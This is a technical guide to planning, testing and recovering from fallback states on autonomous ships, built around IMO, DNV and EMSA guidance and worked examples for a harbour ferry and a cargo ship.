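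The plan has to cover recovering from a fallback state as well as entering it. Under the Code, the conditions and procedures for both should be predefined and testable. IMO also expects the power supply to support the ship throughout the fallback state, and the anchoring equipment to work remotely or automatically. It sets no minimum time that a ship must be able to stay in a fallback state, so designers have to justify their own figure.

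If the ship goes beyond its predefined fallback states, a contingency plan applies. A ship that leaves its OE and cannot enter a fallback state should send a specific alert, because people ashore would otherwise assume that it is carrying out its plan.

Approval has five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The applicant describes the fallback states in the concept of operations, which explains how the ship will work, and updates this document as the design changes. The approved states then go into the record attached to the ship's safety certificate.

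### Norwegian and DNV guidance

Norway's 2020 guidelines for approving vessels like the ferry are in circular RSV 12-2020. Like the Code, the Norwegian approach builds on an IMO procedure for approving designs that depart from the usual rules but are equally safe. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's circulars can expire. *Maritime cyber risk management incorporated into the ISM Code* (2020), from the same series, applied only until 31 December 2025, so an applicant should confirm which guidance is in force before basing a plan on RSV 12-2020.

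Classification societies add their own technical requirements. DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021) describes one approval process for new ship concepts and another for companies that want DNV to verify a particular technology. DNV published a newer edition in December 2024. TradeWinds reported that DNV has also issued class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships. A notation shows that a ship meets a particular set of the society's rules.

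DNV's 2024 guideline and the Code both use the term "fallback state" for what DNV's earlier work for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) called a "minimum risk condition".

### The EMSA risk tool, step by step

EMSA commissioned DNV to develop a method for checking whether an autonomous ship has enough protection against each hazard. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 19 steps. Analysts combine the severity of the worst outcome, the ship's exposure to the conditions that make it possible, and the effectiveness of the mitigations. They do not have to estimate how often the software will fail, since nobody can give a reliable probability for hidden design faults. This suits unknown scenes, whose frequency is also unknown.

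The table applies the tool to one hazard, in which the ferry's perception does not recognise the diver flag ahead. All the entries for the ferry are illustrative.

| Steps | What the analyst records | Entry for the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Mission, phase and function | Carry passengers across the harbour; in transit; classify objects ahead |
| 3–4 | Who or what performs the function, and what it depends on | Perception software; camera, lidar, radar and onboard network |
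| 5 | Unsafe condition, using a list of guidewords | "Incapable/not fit for purpose": the software reports a buoy but misses the flag |
| 6 | Cause | Systemic failure: every component works, but nobody specified a response to this input |
| 7 | Conditions that make an accident possible, and exposure to them | Divers near the route on one crossing in 50: medium exposure |
| 8 | Operational restrictions | Speed limit of 2 knots |
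| 9–10 | Worst outcome without mitigation, and its severity | The thrusters strike two divers: catastrophic, the category for more than one death |
| 11 | Fault detection within the function itself | Anomaly monitor using the same camera |
| 12–13 | Further measures, and whether each one qualifies | An operator who watches the camera continuously qualifies; a lidar-triggered stop does not |
| 14 | Effectiveness of the mitigations | Medium: one qualified measure |
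| 15 | Prevention (optional) | Train the detector on diver flags |
| 16–17 | Risk level, and any argument for changing it | Read from the tool's risk matrix for medium exposure |
| 18 | Effect of different supervision | Effectiveness falls to moderate if the operator only responds to alarms |
| 19 | Further risk controls and assumptions to check | Ask the harbour authority for notice of planned dives |

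The speed limit does not change the severity. In a similar example from Kvinnesland and colleagues, a 5-knot limit makes deaths unlikely in a collision between ships, but a collision with a small leisure craft could still kill several people. Advance notice of dives would help more, because the ferry could keep away from the site. If divers were then near the route on no more than one crossing in 100, exposure would fall from medium to low.

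An easily overlooked rule in step 12 is that the second measure must work even if the first had no effect at all, not just if it worked for a while and then ran out. For example, a plan might have the ferry hold position and return to the quay when its battery runs low. This gives the ferry somewhere to go after a long wait, but it provides only one layer of protection against an unrecognised flag, because a ferry that doesn't detect the flag will neither hold position nor return.

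### When several layers use one camera

In the tool, a measure must be independent of the original failure and of the other measures. To check this, Kvinnesland and colleagues suggest looking for shared components, shared surroundings, dependencies between systems, and common requirements or designs. For navigation hazards, they limit the number of credited measures to the number of independent supervisors that can detect the problem or the number of different ways to detect it, such as camera, radar or lidar, whichever is smaller.

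An anomaly monitor, a vision-language model and a remote operator who all use the forward camera therefore count as only one way of detecting the problem. An operator who looks at the screen only after the monitor's alarm adds no independent detection. The next table, also illustrative, applies this to three hazards.

| Measure | Floating container, clear image | Diver flag, clear image | Swimmer hidden by sun glare |
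|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly monitor (part of the perception function) | Built-in check | Built-in check | May notice the glare, but not the swimmer |
| Operator watching the same camera continuously | Qualifies | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| Automatic stop for any nearby lidar contact | Qualifies | Detects the buoy, but not the divers | Too unreliable to qualify |
| Resulting effectiveness | High | Medium | Moderate at best |

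One can reasonably object to counting the camera only once. In the diver-flag case the camera works well and only the interpretation fails, so a person who looks at the same image provides a largely separate check. The tool allows analysts to split a scenario when different causes need different measures, so they could assess clear and spoiled images separately and argue for more credit in the clear case. They would need evidence that the ship can detect when its image is clear, because otherwise nobody would know which assessment applies.

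The analyst judges whether a measure qualifies, yes or no, according to their confidence in it. This works poorly for anomaly monitors, which differ in how often they miss anomalies. Each qualified measure normally raises effectiveness by one level. Kvinnesland and colleagues base that convention on IEC 61511, an industrial safety standard in which neighbouring levels differ by about a factor of ten. On that scale, a measure should fail no more than about one time in ten. The monitor's test, with ten catches and no misses, was too small to establish that. It would take 35 catches without a miss to bring the lower limit on its detection rate to 90 per cent.

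A long list of fallback states can also give false reassurance. The tool's example ship has an eight-step chain that includes joystick control, direct thruster control and an emergency shutdown. The later steps help when the vessel is hard to control, but Kvinnesland and colleagues do not count them as protection when nobody has noticed the danger.

Designers must reduce a high risk whatever the cost, and a medium risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The tool often produces a medium result because ships have few independent measures. Its developers suggest comparing such a result with the same situation on a vessel with a normal crew. The ferry would probably do badly in that comparison, since a skipper on board has a good chance of seeing a diver flag without waiting for a software alarm.

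### Filling in the record

The IMO record has columns for the conditions of entry and the predefined response. If a ship has several fallback states, the record should also give the order in which the ship uses them. EMSA's SAFEMASS study provides a precedent for writing entry conditions. It described a domestic passenger ship, a short-sea cargo ship and an ocean-going cargo ship, and defined when their functions passed from normal to abnormal operation and then to a minimum risk condition.

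The entries below are illustrations, not approved limits. A "confirmed alarm" means three warnings within five seconds plus an unclassified radar or lidar contact near the track. "Near" means within 300 metres for the cargo ship and 50 metres for the ferry. The official form has no column for reasons, but including them would help reviewers and later designers.

**Cargo ship**

| Waters | Conditions of entry | Response, in order of use | Reason |
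|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | Confirmed alarm, with no operator decision 26 seconds before the last moment to turn; or any active alarm 700 metres before a narrow channel | 1. Turn onto a slow waiting track if chart and radar show clear water. 2. Otherwise slow down and pass as far from the object as possible | The ship can turn in much less distance than it needs to stop |
| Narrow channel | Confirmed alarm after passing the 700-metre point | 1. Continue at the lowest speed that allows good steering. 2. Enter the waiting area beyond the channel | There is no room to turn, and a stopped ship could block the channel |
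| Harbour approach | Confirmed alarm before the last turn towards the planned anchorage | 1. Go slowly to the anchorage and anchor. 2. If it is full, use a waiting track further out | The wait may be long, and the water is shallow enough to anchor |

**Harbour ferry**

| Waters | Conditions of entry | Response, in order of use | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open part of the harbour | Confirmed alarm | 1. Stop and hold position. 2. After 50 seconds without an operator decision, return to the quay if lidar shows a clear route | The ferry stops within a few metres, so a false alarm costs little |
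| Channel used by larger ships | Confirmed alarm | 1. Leave the channel on the side away from the object. 2. Hold position outside it | Larger ships may be unable to stop or go round the ferry |
| Approach to the quay | Confirmed alarm within 30 metres of the quay | 1. Stop, then back away if lidar shows clear water astern. 2. Hold position until an operator docks the ferry | Docking needs an accurate picture of people and small boats close by |
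| Any of these, with people possibly in the water | Possible diver flag or swimmer identified by software or an operator | 1. Move slowly away without crossing the area where people may be. 2. If already inside it, set the thrusters to idle and call the operator | Turning propellers are the main danger |

The last ferry entry overrides the other three. The ferry can leave its thrusters idle only briefly, because a half-knot drift moves it about 5 metres in 20 seconds, so an operator has to decide quickly what to do next. The EMSA tool's example states also include drifting with idle thrusters, as a temporary state that needs further action within a short time.

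The cargo ship's software must also include the COLREG limits on each turn, because an entry containing only "turn" would sometimes produce an illegal manoeuvre.

The contingency plan covers what happens after these responses. If radar shows that the object blocks the channel, the master could order a stop, prepare the anchor and ask VTS to hold back other traffic. If the ferry can neither hold position nor reach a quay, the ROC could send a rescue boat for the passengers. Both measures depend on people outside the ship, who must agree to their part beforehand.

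### Testing the plan

IMO expects a verification and validation plan to cover fallback states and "incorrect and unexpected inputs". Simulation should come before full-scale tests where possible, but it should not replace them. Remote operators should take part in realistic tests before the ship receives its certificates.

A provisional certificate lets a ship begin operating while these tests continue, within an area and period set by the national authority. The ship's individual systems must already have passed their own tests. The ship should also have extra protection during this period, such as an operating mode that differs from the final design. For the cargo ship, that could mean having a crew on the bridge.

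The table suggests tests for an unknown scene. The measures of success are illustrative.

| Test | How to run it | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Vary the object, traffic, wind, current and time of the alarm across thousands of runs | The ship never enters unsafe water or comes closer to another vessel than its limit |
| Staged objects at sea | Place unfamiliar objects in the water, with dummies instead of people | Correct response before the last safe moment, including when the monitor gives no alarm |
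| Ordinary voyages | Record complete trips in different seasons and at different times of day | Number and length of false alarms per trip |
| Alarm during an encounter | Trigger the alarm while a crewed test vessel approaches, first in a simulator | Safe passing distance, and movements that the other officer understands |
| Unanswered handover | Tell the operator to ignore the alert, or to acknowledge it and do nothing | The ship starts its planned response on time |
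| Lost link after takeover | Cut the connection while the rudder is hard over | The ship regains control of itself within the fixed interval |

Some tests need to run the whole chain, from the camera to the final manoeuvre, because an alarm triggered by hand does not test the monitor. Other tests should be run with the monitor off, because a missed alarm is foreseeable and the ship's speed limits and route should still give some protection when it happens.

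Staged objects become less useful as tests once the developers know about them. If engineers adjust the monitor until it detects a particular orange tarpaulin, the next test mainly measures how well it detects that tarpaulin. An independent tester should keep some objects secret and replace them after each round.

Sea trials alone cannot provide enough cases for strong statistical claims. If the ferry responds correctly to all 20 staged objects, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate still extends down to 84 per cent. False alarms are easier to measure because ordinary trips are plentiful. A hundred crossings without an unnecessary fallback would put the upper limit for the false-alarm rate at 3.7 per cent per crossing, and 500 would put it below 0.8 per cent.

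The handover tests should include unannounced drills during normal shifts, because an operator who knows that an alarm is coming will probably respond faster than one who is busy with another ship. The tests should also measure the harm that the response itself could cause, such as a near miss with a following vessel, and a ship should fail if it avoids every staged object by braking in front of other traffic.

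### Returning to normal operation

The Code does not specify who may end a fallback state. Software can reasonably clear a brief warning if its only effect was an entry in the ship's log. Once the ship has entered a fallback state, the master or an operator authorised by the master should decide whether to resume normal operation.

Since the anomaly score can return to normal while the danger remains, a sound recovery procedure needs other evidence as well. It could run as follows:

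1. The operator identifies the object, or confirms with another sensor or a person on the scene that the ship is clear of the area where it may be.
2. The operator rules out people in distress, if necessary with help from the coastguard or a nearby vessel.
3. The monitor stays below its exit threshold for a set time, while radar, lidar and the chart agree about the surroundings.
4. The master approves the route back, including any new area to avoid.
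5. The ship resumes at reduced speed and returns to full speed only after a further period without an alarm.

When nobody can explain the alarm, the ship can still leave the area, subject to restrictions, but the log should record the cause as unknown. An operator who enters "false alarm" just to finish the form could mislead the engineers who later adjust the monitor.

Kvinnesland and colleagues allow for recovery to a degraded but safe condition as well as to normal operation. The degraded condition is useful when a camera remains unreliable but the ship can continue slowly on radar in open water. They also note that remote manual control is not necessarily a fallback state. If an operator steers the ferry past the buoy and then lets go of the joystick, the software still has to meet its own conditions before it takes over.

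Hysteresis prevents the alarm from flickering, but a ship can still fall back each time it resumes. The ferry might leave the quay, meet the same patch of glare, stop, recover and stop again. One remedy is to limit how often the ship can resume by itself. After a second fallback for the same reason within 30 minutes, for example, an operator would have to take the ferry through that part of the crossing, or the company would suspend the service until the light changed. The ferry must still be able to enter a fallback state a third time if it meets a real danger.

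### What to record

Under the Code, a ship should store its data for at least 30 days. The logs should contain enough detail to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions and remote control. They should survive an incident and be available to the national authority and accident investigators. For all ships under the Code, IMO also applies the existing SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box.

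For an anomaly alarm, a useful record would include:

- the original image, the model's description of it and the anomaly score
- the positions of nearby vessels and the state of the other sensors
- the responses that the software considered and the one it chose
- what the operator saw, when the operator acknowledged it, and every later command
- who ended the fallback state and on what evidence
- the version of every model and threshold in use

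The version numbers matter especially when a model runs in the cloud, because its supplier may update it without any change on the ship. Without these numbers, engineers may be unable to reproduce a decision a few weeks later.

Storage is a minor obstacle, since one image a second for 30 days comes to about 2.6 million images, or 1.3 terabytes at half a megabyte each. But 30 days is short for studying rare events or seasonal glare, so an operator should keep alarm records for much longer, ideally for as long as the same software is in use.

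Engineers can reduce false alarms by adding harmless scenes from the log to the monitor's stored experience, but adding a mislabeled scene is dangerous. If someone labels a missed diver flag as an ordinary buoy and adds the image, the monitor may become less likely to react to the next diver flag. A second person should review each addition, and the company should repeat the detection tests before using the new version.

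### When a whole fleet raises the alarm

Most of the plan is written for a problem on one ship while the others operate normally. But fog can affect ships across a region at the same time, and a faulty software update can affect an entire fleet. If three ships each spent 1 per cent of their time in a fallback state, and the causes were independent, all three would be in one together for about one hour in a million, or one hour every 114 years. A single fog bank could put all three in a fallback state on the same morning.

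The remote operators would then face several emergencies at once. A fleet of 12 cargo ships might have one operator for every three ships, with each operator able to control only one ship at a time. If each ship needs three minutes of attention, the last ship in each group waits six minutes for its operator. At 12 knots, it would travel 2.2 kilometres in that time. Every ship therefore needs a fallback response that it can complete without an operator.

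A company's ship schedule can also weaken its protection. Kvinnesland and colleagues describe one operator supervising two vessels as they enter port at the same time. A measure that depends on continuous attention may then no longer qualify for either vessel. Staggering the arrivals solves the problem on an ordinary day, but fog or a bad update can disrupt the schedule. The plan should therefore limit how many ships may be in demanding waters at once and provide enough spare operators to handle an alarm shared by several ships.

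Stopping the whole fleet could create a new hazard. With the anchor chain length used earlier, each anchored cargo ship needs a circle about 440 metres across. Five such circles in a row would take up 2.2 kilometres, more than many anchorages near a port would have free. Ships waiting at slow speed in the same area could cross one another's tracks. The ROC should assign each ship its own waiting place in advance, keep ships that have not yet sailed at their berths, and let those in open water slow down instead of stopping.

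The right fleet response depends on the cause. Alarms from several ships in one area point to fog or smoke, while alarms from distant ships with the same new software point to the update. IMO expects an abnormal condition that affects more than one ship to count as an alarm, the category for conditions that need immediate attention. A single fleet alarm would spare operators a dozen separate messages, but it should not hide the individual ones, because one of the ships in the fog may also have a person in the water ahead.

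For fog, the company can use a prepared plan with lower speeds, and the COLREG rules for restricted visibility apply to every ship in the fog. A faulty update is harder to handle because the alarm may be the only sign of a deeper fault. The safest approach is to install an update on one ship at its berth, compare its alarms with those of the old version over many voyages, and then install it on other ships a few at a time. Each ship should keep the old version available but switch back only when it is somewhere safe, since the monitor may be offline during a restart.

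Some software updates will also need official approval. Under the Code, an update that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can count as a major modification, which calls for an additional survey. The company should review its concept of operations whenever the software changes.

### Experience from real ships

Most of the published plans discussed here were written for hypothetical ships: EMSA's three SAFEMASS ships, DNV's 80-metre cargo ship and the example in the risk tool. The Trondheim ferry carried real passengers, but its public trial lasted only three weeks. None of this work establishes how often a ship in regular service would enter a fallback state because of an unknown scene, or how often the response would go wrong.

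The Code could help fill that gap, because approved ships will have written entry conditions and logs to compare them with. However, it calls for access by authorities and investigators, not for publication, so other designers may learn little from an event that ended safely.

IMO is still planning its experience-building phase. The phase would be most useful if governments collected the same few figures from every ship: hours under way, alarms, fallback entries, unnecessary manoeuvres, takeover times and repeated entries. The reports should also include near misses and missed alarms, because otherwise a ship that never raises an alarm would appear to be the safest in the fleet.
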